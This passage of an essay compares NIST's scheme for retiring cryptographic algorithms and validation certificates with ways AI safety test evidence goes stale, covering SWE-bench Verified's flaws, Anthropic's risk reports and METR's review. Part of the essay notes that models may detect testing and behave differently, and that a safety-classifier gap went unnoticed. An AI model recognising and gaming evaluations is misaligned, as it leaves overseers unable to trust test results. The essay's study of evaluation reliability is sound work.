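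An attack could plausibly make one curve unsafe and leave a longer one usable. P-256 has a strength of 128 bits and P-384 a strength of 192, half the key length in each case. If a new attack took only 2^(n/3) operations on an *n*-bit curve, P-256 would drop to about 85 bits, close to the level NIST abandoned in 2013, but P-384 would still have 128.

However, the list is weak evidence for such an attack. Garrett points out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each broad type, so an algorithm's absence from its recommendations doesn't mean it is insecure. None of the flagged algorithms was approved for national security systems, and the NSA did not call them broken, as Matishak and Martin note. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects other hints. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken in the cryptographers'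 sense. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. But Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice.

In its 3 December statement calling for new projections, NIST also told organisations to speed up their transition, starting with high-risk systems. According to Soghoian, NIST added that it would soon publish a more aggressive timetable for deprecating the older algorithms. It had finalised the previous timetable 37 days earlier, so the absence of Ounsworth's clause did not prevent NIST from moving its dates.

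Two days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies kept their methods secret. They had expected to take several years to move their own systems to quantum-resistant algorithms, but now planned to finish in the first half of 2027.

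| Date | Announcement | Cryptography concerned | Formal NIST status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Lattice results and CIRG's assessment | ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Unchanged |
| 2 December | Joint US government statement | Unnamed algorithms now in use | Unchanged |
| 2 December | NSA advice | Older public-key algorithms in national security systems | Unchanged, and NIST's statuses don't normally apply there |
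| 3 December | NIST statement | Post-quantum standards and the algorithms they will replace | Unchanged, but faster deprecation to come |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI statement | Unnamed algorithms, but not the post-quantum standards | Unchanged |

No algorithm changed status that week, so an agency that looked up P-256 on 6 December would still have found it listed as acceptable. In the edition in force, "acceptable" implies that no security risk is known. If Valsorda is right, that was false and people in government knew it, though the status would still have been accurate under the draft's narrower definition.

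### What a trigger needs

Secret findings are difficult for any scheme that responds to events, because the response can reveal the secret. If NIST had deprecated P-256 alone on 3 December, every attacker would have known to look for a weakness in it. Bringing forward the date for all the older public-key algorithms reveals less, but it leaves data owners to judge a risk without the most important fact, much as Dual_EC_DRBG users were expected to in 2010.

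Public events are easier to use. NIST could, for example, announce that it will review an RSA key length once the public factoring record comes within 200 bits of it. This rule would have triggered a review of 1,024-bit keys in February 2020, when researchers factored an 829-bit number. Archives would then have had more than six years to timestamp their old signatures before the results of September 2026. The 200-bit margin is arbitrary, but NIST could set it in advance and anyone could check whether the record had come within it.

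A trigger should usually lead to a review instead of an automatic downgrade, as the lattice results show. If NIST had promised to deprecate any algorithm as soon as someone published an attack that was faster in principle, it would have deprecated ML-KEM on 30 November, and some agencies would have put off replacing their elliptic curves. Two days later, the government warned about weaknesses in cryptography already in use. CIRG had two weeks with the lattice results before they became public and could explain that the attack was impractical, but under a fixed rule that explanation would have made no difference.

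An emergency ban also can't take effect faster than people can replace the algorithm. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what they found and are in a hurry, are allowing themselves until the middle of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. NIST estimates that adoption across all deployed technology takes 10 to 20 years. Soghoian compares a rushed migration to preparing for the year 2000 without the years of planning and testing, and warns that it could take important systems offline. Richard Horne of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre asked most users to take a "measured approach", while urging those with sensitive data to move faster.

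The delay is shorter for organisations that have already installed the replacement. Dual_EC_DRBG was easy to drop because most products had another generator. Similarly, most web servers already had AES when Firefox dropped RC4. Deadlines help get the replacement installed, which takes years and tends to be postponed. Once the replacement is in place, an agency can switch off the old algorithm as soon as the evidence against it is strong enough.

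That still depends on someone publishing the evidence. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at new findings for the agency. Under such rules, NIST and the public could learn of a weakness later than they do now, and the conditions of a published trigger would then be met later too. An early date is safer for an agency that has to protect its data in the meantime.

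## Who enforces a status, and what happens to certificates

NIST decides which algorithms are acceptable, but it doesn't inspect agencies' computers to see which ones they run. Its decisions mostly affect agencies through purchasing. Federal agencies have to protect sensitive information with products tested under the FIPS 140 standard. When NIST disallows an algorithm, a product that uses it can lose its place on the list of products suitable for new systems.

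### Buying tested cryptography

The tests apply to a cryptographic module, the part of a product that encrypts, signs and handles keys. It may be a software library inside a larger program or a complete device such as a smart card. An accredited independent laboratory checks that the module computes each algorithm correctly and tests the whole module against FIPS 140. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which jointly run the validation programme, review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), the programme is meant to give agencies a security measure to use when buying equipment.

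Agencies have not been legally able to waive these standards since 2002. In an overview archived in 2023, NIST treats data encrypted with unvalidated cryptography as unprotected plaintext. Under the rules, then, a file that an agency encrypts with a correct but unvalidated implementation of AES counts as unencrypted.

On its *Validated Modules* page, last updated in June 2026, NIST advises buyers to ask the vendor for a signed letter with the certificate number and to compare the product with the entry in NIST's database. The version must match and, for software, the operating environment must also match the one in which the laboratory tested it. The system works in large part because a purchasing officer can do this without knowing any cryptography.

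### The 2011 design

In February 2011, a month after the first edition of SP 800-131A, Barker, Roginsky and two colleagues published a draft companion, SP 800-131B, which explained how an algorithm's status would affect validation.

| Status of the algorithm | New products | Products already validated |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Eligible for validation | Stay valid |
| Deprecated | Eligible until the deprecated period ends | Stay valid until then |
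| Legacy use | Eligible, for decrypting or verifying | Stay valid |
| Disallowed | Not eligible | NIST reviews the record and revokes or annotates it |

The first two rows are almost the same. In 2012, when 1,024-bit RSA signatures were deprecated, a vendor could still get a certificate for a new product that made them. The vendor only had to mention the coming ban in the module's security policy, a document on how to use the module. The old random number generators were an exception. Before the ban on them took effect, the draft would have closed validation to new products that used them.

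If a ban covered a whole algorithm, NIST would revoke the algorithm's validation and delete the algorithm from the approved list on the module's certificate. If the ban covered only some key lengths, NIST would annotate the algorithm's own record and leave the module's certificate unchanged. For example, suppose a laboratory had tested a module's RSA code with both 1,024-bit and 2,048-bit keys. Signing with the shorter keys was banned from 1 January 2014, but the module's certificate would not have changed.

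Two-key Triple DES was harder still because NIST planned to disallow it for encryption but keep it for decryption, and the tests didn't distinguish between the two uses. They showed only that the code ran correctly. Many certificates were also old, and Barker and Roginsky warned that an entry might contain too little information to tell whether the module still met the rules. They made users responsible for checking that the algorithms and key sizes in their own systems complied.

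In the draft, Barker and Roginsky recommended that laboratories test new implementations of disallowed algorithms but not submit the results, so a product could pass every test and never get a certificate. They wanted the testing because some agencies would still need these algorithms for a while to communicate with old devices, and a badly written implementation could make things worse.

NIST retired the draft in April 2012 and moved its contents into the implementation guidance for FIPS 140-2, the version of the standard then in use.

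### Active, historical and revoked certificates

The programme now has three statuses of its own, which apply to certificates.

| Certificate | New systems | Existing systems | Who makes the risk decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Agencies may use the module | Agencies may use the module | NIST, by validating it |
| Historical | Agencies should leave it out | Agencies may keep it after assessing the risk | The agency |
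| Revoked | Not permitted | Not permitted | NIST, by revoking it |

A certificate becomes historical after five years, or earlier if the rules change and the vendor hasn't updated the record. For example, the current certificate for the Go programming language's cryptographic module will expire on 12 November 2031.

A historical certificate and its documents may no longer correctly describe how to use the module within the rules, but NIST stresses that the certificate has not been revoked. An agency using the module then decides whether to keep it, based on where and how the agency uses it.

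NIST's rules on buying more copies of a module on the historical list have varied. In an older notice, NIST ruled out the list for federal procurement. In the standard notice it attaches to a historical certificate, NIST tells agencies not to include the module in new procurements, but on its *Validated Modules* page it allows them to buy the module for legacy systems. An agency replacing a broken card in an old system could find the purchase allowed or ruled out, depending on which page it reads.

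The SKIPJACK cipher, which NIST disallowed for encryption at the end of 2010, shows how downgrading an algorithm affects a product that uses it. NIST's *Certificate #6* covers the Palladium Fortezza Crypto Card, a hardware module with three approved algorithms. It lists the card as historical because "Skipjack is no longer approved". One of the other two algorithms is SHA-1, which agencies may still use for some purposes, but the certificate has a single status for the whole card. An agency could decide to keep the card to decrypt old files, but it presumably couldn't keep encrypting with SKIPJACK, because SP 800-131A disallows that regardless of the card's status.

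One downgrade can affect a large part of the market. In *CMVP Has Begun Archiving!*, the consultancy Corsec counted 1,332 certificates in the first batch to leave the active list after the ban on the older random number generators at the end of 2015. Many more left on 1 July 2022, when NIST enforced requirements for key establishment it had published in April 2018. FedRAMP's *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022) describes that move for providers of cloud services to the government.

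Vendors could get some of these modules back onto the active list. In the random number transition they had until 31 January 2017, and if a module already complied with the new rules, a laboratory only had to confirm it. When the key-wrapping rules later changed, NIST let vendors correct the certificate and security policy without changing the module, though it wouldn't extend the expiry date. A module could become historical and then active again with the same code.

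Once a certificate is revoked, the agency has no choice but to stop using the module, and the vendor may no longer cite the certificate to show compliance. NIST used to revoke more readily. When it withdrew approval from methods with less than 80 bits of strength, it edited the affected certificates and marked a module as revoked if its validation no longer held. In the later transitions, it moved modules to the historical list instead, so that agencies didn't have to shut down working systems because of a gap in the paperwork.

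### Grading a test and grading an algorithm

A certificate records that a particular version of a module met a particular set of requirements when a laboratory tested it. Later events cannot make that untrue, but they can change how much an agency can infer from the result today. SP 800-131A grades algorithms, whereas the validation programme grades evidence about products, and the two grades can differ.

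| Example | Algorithm's status | Certificate's status |
|---|---|---|
| AES in a newly tested module | Acceptable | Active |
| AES in a module whose certificate is six years old | Acceptable | Historical |
| Signing in 2031 with 3,072-bit RSA, in a module tested in 2028 | Deprecated | Probably active |
| Encrypting with SKIPJACK on the Fortezza card | Disallowed | Historical |

In the second row, nobody doubts the security of AES. But since the module was validated, laboratories have learned new ways to test modules and NIST has revised its guidance, and the vendor hasn't had the module checked against either. The five-year limit forces that check even if nobody has found a fault. The rule is crude, since a simple module may change less in ten years than a complicated one does in one, but it's easy to apply.

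Evidence can also depend on other evidence. Some modules borrow functions from a second module with its own certificate. If the second certificate expires first, the first goes with it:

last active day ≤ min(own expiry date, expiry date of the borrowed module's certificate)

This is another minimum rule, like the one for signatures. A vendor gains nothing by renewing its own certificate if it builds on a module whose certificate will expire next year.

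A certificate also covers only the conditions that were tested. Go's certificate applies only when the module is in its approved mode, and it gives no assurance about the strength of keys that come from outside the module. NIST doesn't assess the supplier's ownership or reputation and leaves that to the buyer.

### The end of FIPS 140-2

NIST planned to move all active FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list at once after 21 September 2026, a date it had published by March 2023. Until then, agencies could put modules with those certificates into new systems. NIST had begun validating modules under the new version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, on 22 September 2020. From April 2022 it accepted reports under FIPS 140-2 only if they left the certificate's expiry date unchanged.

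The programme seems to have kept to its schedule. Ivezic (2026) reported the move in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* on the day it was due, and updated the article two days later without mentioning a postponement. However, the programme's overview, which NIST last reviewed on 20 November, still gives the number of active modules as over 1,000, while a collection of FIPS 140-3 records from December contains only 854. If the collection is complete, either some older certificates are still active or the overview is out of date. The second is more likely, because a number like that is easy to forget when revising a page.

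If the move went as planned, an agency could put a FIPS 140-2 module into a new system on Monday but not on Tuesday, even though the module had become no weaker. NIST had given at least three and a half years' notice, during which vendors could have their modules retested.

### A deadline without a certified product

Vendors also need certificates for the post-quantum algorithms, but few exist. The December collection in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) has 854 records, of which 23, or fewer than 3%, cover ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Fourteen cover ML-DSA, the signature algorithm. Eight of those 14 are for software, and six of the eight date from November 2026.

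Testing takes time. OpenSSL, a widely used free software library, included both algorithms in an April 2025 release. Its FIPS 140-3 certificate followed about 19 months later, in November 2026. Meanwhile, ordinary internet users could already have quantum-resistant key establishment in their browsers, but an agency that needed validated cryptography had to wait.

Many agencies have to wait longer, because an agency that bought a finished product usually can't replace the cryptographic library inside it. Updating OpenSSL on the same computer doesn't help if the manufacturer built its own copy into the program. The manufacturer has to adopt the validated version, test it in the product and release an update. Hurst points out that agencies could end up with a deadline they have no way to meet.

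So the rule that helps NIST retire old algorithms also slows the adoption of new ones. An agency worried about the unnamed weaknesses that the government announced in December 2026 may have to keep using a certified elliptic-curve product because the better one has no certificate yet. A hybrid partly solves this, since NIST has confirmed a route for hybrid key exchange under FIPS 140, but that route doesn't help with signatures.

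Dropping the requirement quickly would be risky, though, because testing is meant to catch some of the bugs that Mattsson warned of in new implementations. A more promising remedy would be to test faster and to start while an algorithm is still a draft.

### Can the data owner judge the risk?

Purchasing rules work best for a ban, because a certificate may not show that an algorithm is deprecated. Under the 2011 design, products with a deprecated algorithm stayed valid until the ban. If NIST treats RSA the same way, products that use it can keep active certificates through 2035, and a buyer who looks one up after 2030 may see no sign of a risk to examine.

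To examine the risk, the data owner has to know at least which systems use the algorithm and what data they protect. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported how far 24 large agencies had progressed in preparing for quantum computers. The auditors chose three practices as criteria, based on guidance from the White House budget office. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) also gives reasons for the agencies' poor results.

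| Practice | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Keep a yearly inventory of systems with vulnerable cryptography | Expertise in cryptography and a process for building the inventory |
| Identify the money needed to replace it | A process for estimating the cost |
| Test post-quantum algorithms within the agency | Plans to guide the testing |

Only one of the 24 agencies had fully addressed any of the three practices, and it had fully addressed just one, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026).

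The inventories matter most for risk decisions. Most left out some of the agency's high-impact systems or high-value assets, which the government wants to protect first. Some didn't record details such as the operating system, and agencies had listed the vulnerable algorithms in their priority systems only piecemeal. Agencies lacked automated tools as well as expertise. Officials at one department said that its unclassified systems support more than four million computers and other devices, and that it had trouble devising an inventory process for such a complex environment.

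GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 of the agencies. Twelve agencies agreed, two agreed in part, seven took no position, and one disagreed with three of its four recommendations. The Department of the Interior didn't respond. White House cyber officials replied that they had always meant the inventories to become more detailed each year.

The findings are a little old, since the audit ran from February 2024 to September 2025, when GAO first issued a restricted version of the report. *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the budget office ordered agencies in June 2026 to migrate in phases and submit a plan. The plans were due by the end of October, so some agencies have probably filled gaps since the audit.

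GAO didn't examine how agencies decide whether to accept the risk of a deprecated algorithm or a historical module. But an agency can't weigh the risk of using an algorithm in a system it hasn't listed. The agencies GAO reviewed were also among the government's largest, and smaller agencies are unlikely to have more cryptographers than they do.

Even a skilled agency may be unable to find out what cryptographic software it is running. Hurst notes that one program can contain several versions of OpenSSL, each serving a different function, and that a customer who can't rebuild the program depends on the manufacturer to say which version does what. The data owner is responsible for the decision, but the manufacturer has much of the information needed to make it.

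There is still a good reason to leave the decision with the agency, which knows better than NIST what each module protects. But the agency also needs technical knowledge, which GAO's results suggest many agencies lack.

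## How AI safety evidence is retired today

An agency can look up whether NIST still accepts an algorithm or a certificate, but anyone who relies on an old test of an AI model usually has to work out for themselves whether the result is still valid. They have to check whether the developer has changed the model, whether the test still works and whether a newer result contradicts it. Some developers are now required to revisit their evidence every few months or after certain events, but these requirements mostly cover the overall conclusion about a model's risks and seldom the individual pieces of evidence behind it.

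### Five ways a result goes out of date

Safety evidence can stop applying when the developer replaces the model. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered its model Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable ones. The nonprofit METR, which tests advanced AI models, reviewed the part about automated research and development (R&D). According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, neither Anthropic's claims nor METR's own applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. This did not make the February results false for the models they covered.

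A result can also go out of date while the model stays the same, because people learn how to get better performance from it. The research group Epoch AI tests models on programming problems with a scaffold, software that lets a model read files and run code. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI significantly upgraded this scaffold in February 2026, so an earlier score may understate what the same model can do with the new version.

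Prompting matters too. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its policy history that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the tester lets the model try several times and keeps the best answer. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 0.64

An attacker who can tell which attempt worked would care about the 64%, but a tester who allowed only one attempt would have reported 5%.

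Tests lose their value as evidence when they saturate, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer distinguish between them. By August 2026 this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated R&D, according to a blogger's reading of the company's second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A developer can't use a test its model passes to argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence.

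Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. Whether that ruins a safety argument depends on what the developer claims. A model that has seen the answers looks more capable than it is, so if it still fails a test of dangerous skills, the leak hasn't weakened the case for safety. But a model that has seen the questions in a test of good behaviour may get a better score than it deserves. If a test of dangerous skills marks correct answers as wrong, it understates the model's abilities and can make a dangerous model look harmless.

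A model may also detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) declines to guarantee the safety of a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". The test score does not show whether this has happened. If researchers found that a model had recognised one test, they would have to reconsider its results on similar tests, much as key owners had to suspect every key generated with Dual_EC_DRBG.

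Finally, the systems around a model can change. Anthropic screens requests and answers with classifiers, separate AI models trained to catch dangerous material. In August 2026 it disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in this screening. It then retroactively revised its rating of the risk that someone would use its models to make known chemical or biological weapons, although the new rating was still no higher than low. The gap was an old fault rather than a new change, but it affected the evidence similarly, because testing the model alone couldn't show whether the classifiers were working.

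A developer always knows when it releases a new model, so a rule can require fresh evidence at that point. It may not know that a filter has failed or that a model has recognised a test. Regular reviews are more useful for those problems, as long as someone checks the old assumptions rather than just copying them into the next report.

### How OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and published detailed reasons. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and passes if the new code satisfies tests it can't see. The benchmark measures coding skill, not safety, but OpenAI tracks progress in such skills under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to make safety decisions about its models.

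SWE-bench Verified is a repaired version of an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test caused the slowdown. It chose 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers examined each one.

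| Flaw | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand one particular way of writing the solution | 49 | 35.5% |
| The tests check for something the description leaves out | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

In one problem, the tests required a function called get_annotation, but that name does not appear in the description. A correct solution that used a different name would fail.

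If all 82 of these problems were impossible and the other 418 were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best model was less than three points below that, so the test could measure almost no further improvement.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been nearly impossible. One required a setting called edit_only that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original human solution or exact details of the description, and Google's model could do so when given only the problem's ID.

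The unfair tests lowered scores and the leaked solutions raised them, but nobody could say by how much for a given model, so a developer couldn't correct an old score by adding or subtracting points.

On 23 February OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It advised other developers to do the same and to use SWE-bench Pro for now. It gave no notice period, but developers hardly needed one because they can run a new test on an existing model without replacing any equipment. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that benchmarks are quicker and cheaper to retire than training datasets.

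OpenAI gave much less guidance on old scores. It called the benchmark unsuitable for the most advanced models at current performance levels, which leaves open whether a low score from 2024 is still informative. It probably is, since a model that solved 20% of the problems was almost certainly worse at programming than one that solved 70%. OpenAI advises developers to stop using the benchmark, while Epoch AI still lists it and publishes results with the label "Flawed".

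OpenAI later audited the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. It had warned in February that the newer test wasn't perfect, but it had looked mainly for leaked answers, which were much rarer in it than in the old test. OpenAI noted in the audit that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases. Anyone who replaces a test because of one flaw should also check the new test for other flaws.

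### What developers must update, and when

Anthropic's policy began with a binary rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in the first version to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It also had to repeat its tests every three months, an interval that proved too ambitious, as NIST's first deadlines did. It finished one round three days late, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months so that testers wouldn't have to rush.

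The version effective from 8 July 2026 requires Anthropic to report both on a schedule and after certain events. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, describing its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated R&D.

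Both triggers respond to new models. If an outside researcher finds a much better way of prompting an older model, Anthropic can wait for the next scheduled report. The company also decides for itself whether a model is "significantly" more capable.

Anthropic's reports do use grades, such as "very low" and "low", but these describe the risk, not the evidence. A "low" based on tests that a model clearly failed looks the same as a "low" based on saturated tests and expert judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated R&D, but acknowledged that its evidence was weakening and that ruling this out with confidence was becoming more difficult and more subjective. As a precaution, it had already decided to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the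 threshold.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a longer list of triggers. The Code is voluntary, and companies that don't follow it can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules.

A company that follows the Code sends the EU's AI Office a report before it puts a model on the market. In the report, the company has to explain why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report. It therefore commits to the conditions for an update before it knows whether they will be inconvenient. NIST could do the same for RSA by linking a review to the public factoring record.

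The other grounds for an update cover most of the ways evidence weakens, including further training, new tools, more computing power when the model runs, new uses, serious incidents and near misses. A company must also update its report if something has materially undermined its earlier tests or if testing methods have greatly improved. If the company is changing the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the changed model reaches the market. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish it.

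The Code also sets a date. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with three exceptions:

- the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed since the last report
- the company will release a more capable model within a month
- the model counts as similarly safe to one that has already been through an assessment

The first exception saves companies from writing the same report twice, but a model can become less safe without changing, as SHA-1 did. The Code's event triggers still apply to an unchanged model, but they work only if the company notices that its old tests no longer hold. A scheduled review would have required the company to check those tests.

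| Rule | Dated | Triggered | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy, 2023 | Tests every three months | Pause if protections aren't ready for the next level | Binary |
| Anthropic's policy of July 2026 | Report every three to six months | Extra analysis of a more capable or riskier model | Graded, for the level of risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Update every six months, with exceptions | Update if the safety argument is materially weaker | Binary: acceptable or not |

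### METR and the factor of two

Anthropic's August 2026 report contains an example of what a binary threshold can hide. The company's policy calls for stronger protections if its AI progress becomes twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. The threshold is met whether Anthropic observes this or only expects it.

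Doubling here means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, which multiplies to a factor of 9. Two such years in one would give a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR also read a private version, in which the company was less certain. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

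The estimate is 1.5% below the threshold of two, a difference far too small to matter given how uncertain the estimate is. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording may have been accurate, but it understated the acceleration because readers could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, about twelve weeks after the report. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR was less convinced by Anthropic's claim about its early warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed.

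Most of the staff involved in a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from this that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Earlier the same week, Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

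Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers speed up. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kind of material is missing. They still have to rely on Anthropic or METR to tell them when a redacted result goes out of date. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence.

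Anthropic's policy requires an external review only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that the company believes has crossed the threshold. So a company that puts its speed-up at 1.97 doesn't have to let an outsider check whether the figure is really 2.1. Anthropic brought in METR anyway, but the requirement would be more useful if it also covered models judged to be just below the threshold.

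### Proposals for retiring evidence

In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases, which draw on methods from the self-driving car industry to link evidence more closely to the argument it supports. The developer attaches measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case and monitors them after release. Suppose a developer claims that a model can't help hackers because it solves fewer than 20% of the problems in a hacking test. If better prompting raises the score to 25%, the developer has to review that claim and any conclusion that depends on it. The developer no longer has to reread the whole safety case to find out what a new result affects, but someone still has to decide how far to rely on the claim during the review.

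San Joaquin and colleagues address the tests instead. They give seven reasons to retire a benchmark:

- models score close to the maximum
- the answers have leaked
- the mix of questions is unbalanced
- too many of the answers are wrong
- the task no longer matters
- the test relies on assumptions that no longer hold
- words or labels have changed their meaning

Some of these problems can affect a benchmark from its first day. If 99 of 100 examples in a test for dangerous messages are harmless, a model can score 99% by calling everything harmless. An earlier study found errors in 57% of the questions it analysed from the virology part of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical limits, such as a maximum error rate. They want people to apply the criteria like case law, with each decision guiding the next.

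San Joaquin and colleagues propose letting a benchmark's developer or an outside body deprecate it fully or in part. Outside bodies matter because companies have little reason to retire tests that make their models look good, and some benchmarks no longer have maintainers. Whoever makes the decision publishes a report with the reasons, an effective date, an alternative and advice on interpreting old results. If an outside body decides, the benchmark's developers can appeal. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office could keep a list of deprecated safety-critical tests and require companies to update their published results.

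The paper illustrates this with an invented notice for the original SWE-bench, based on real flaws. The notice is announced in May 2025 and takes effect that November. After that, nobody should use the faulty problems to compare models, but people can use the others with caution if they document the limitations. The recommended alternative is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned seven months after the paper appeared.

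This is fairly close to NIST's scheme, but "deprecated" means something different. NIST lets people use a deprecated algorithm if they accept the risk, while San Joaquin and colleagues want people to stop using a deprecated benchmark for current and future models.

| NIST status | Nearest equivalent for a benchmark |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | The benchmark is not on a deprecation list |
| Deprecated | The sound part of a partly deprecated benchmark, for use with caution |
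| Legacy use | Authorised use for archives, research or legal investigations |
| Disallowed | The faulty part of the benchmark, or all of it after full deprecation |

However, the proposal applies to benchmarks, not individual results. A score on a good benchmark can still be outdated if the tester used weak prompts or the developer has since given the model new tools. NIST avoids this problem by grading certificates separately from algorithms. A list of deprecated benchmarks also wouldn't cover the many important safety tests that aren't benchmarks, such as those in which human specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. The results of those tests depend on who the specialists are and which techniques they know.

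## A four-status scheme applied to one AI safety test

NIST's four statuses could also apply to individual test results, which a list of deprecated benchmarks does not cover. Relying on a result for a new decision, such as releasing a model, corresponds to signing or encrypting something new. Using it to understand or audit a past decision corresponds to verifying an old signature or decrypting an old file.

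Parts of such a scheme have already been proposed. San Joaquin and colleagues would retire benchmarks in stages, and Cârlan and colleagues would attach indicators to a claim so that a change in the indicators prompts a review. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills, and call for a protocol for revising the argument when circumstances change. The definitions below are new, though adapted from the 2024 draft by Barker and Roginsky. The statuses given to real tests are also new, and no developer or regulator has endorsed them.

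### From algorithms to evidence items

| Status | What people may do with the evidence item |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Use it to support a new decision, for the stated claim and model version |
| Deprecated | Use it to support a new decision, but only after examining its known weakness and publishing why they accept the risk |
| Legacy use | Use it only to understand or audit a decision that relied on it |
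| Disallowed | Not use it to support a new decision |

As in the NIST draft, an item that is disallowed for new decisions normally moves to legacy use for old ones. Nobody may use it to justify releasing a model, but an auditor may still consult it to understand an earlier decision to release one.

The deprecated status is stricter here than at NIST because it requires a written record. A developer that releases a model on weak evidence endangers other people's networks, and those people should at least be able to read the developer's reasons, whereas an agency that uses weak encryption mainly endangers its own data.

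A piece of evidence has a status only in relation to a particular claim. If a model takes over a test network, the result is acceptable as support for the claim that it can do so and disallowed as support for the claim that it can't. If the model fails, the result becomes weaker evidence that it can't as people learn to get more out of the model, whereas a single success remains enough to show that it can. Review dates therefore matter mainly for claims that a model can't do something.

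It is less obvious what counts as a new decision. A developer that released a model in March and still offers it in December is deciding to keep it available, because it could switch the model off. That decision needs current evidence even though the developer hasn't released the model again. This fits the usual practice described in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), in which engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they decommission the system.

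A developer can't switch off a model after publishing its weights, so downgrading the safety evidence later won't affect the release. The evidence has to be good enough at release to cover the whole time people may use the model. An agency has the same problem when it encrypts information that must stay secret for 15 years. Goemans and colleagues conclude that safety cases for models with published weights may need more foresight.

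### What a record needs

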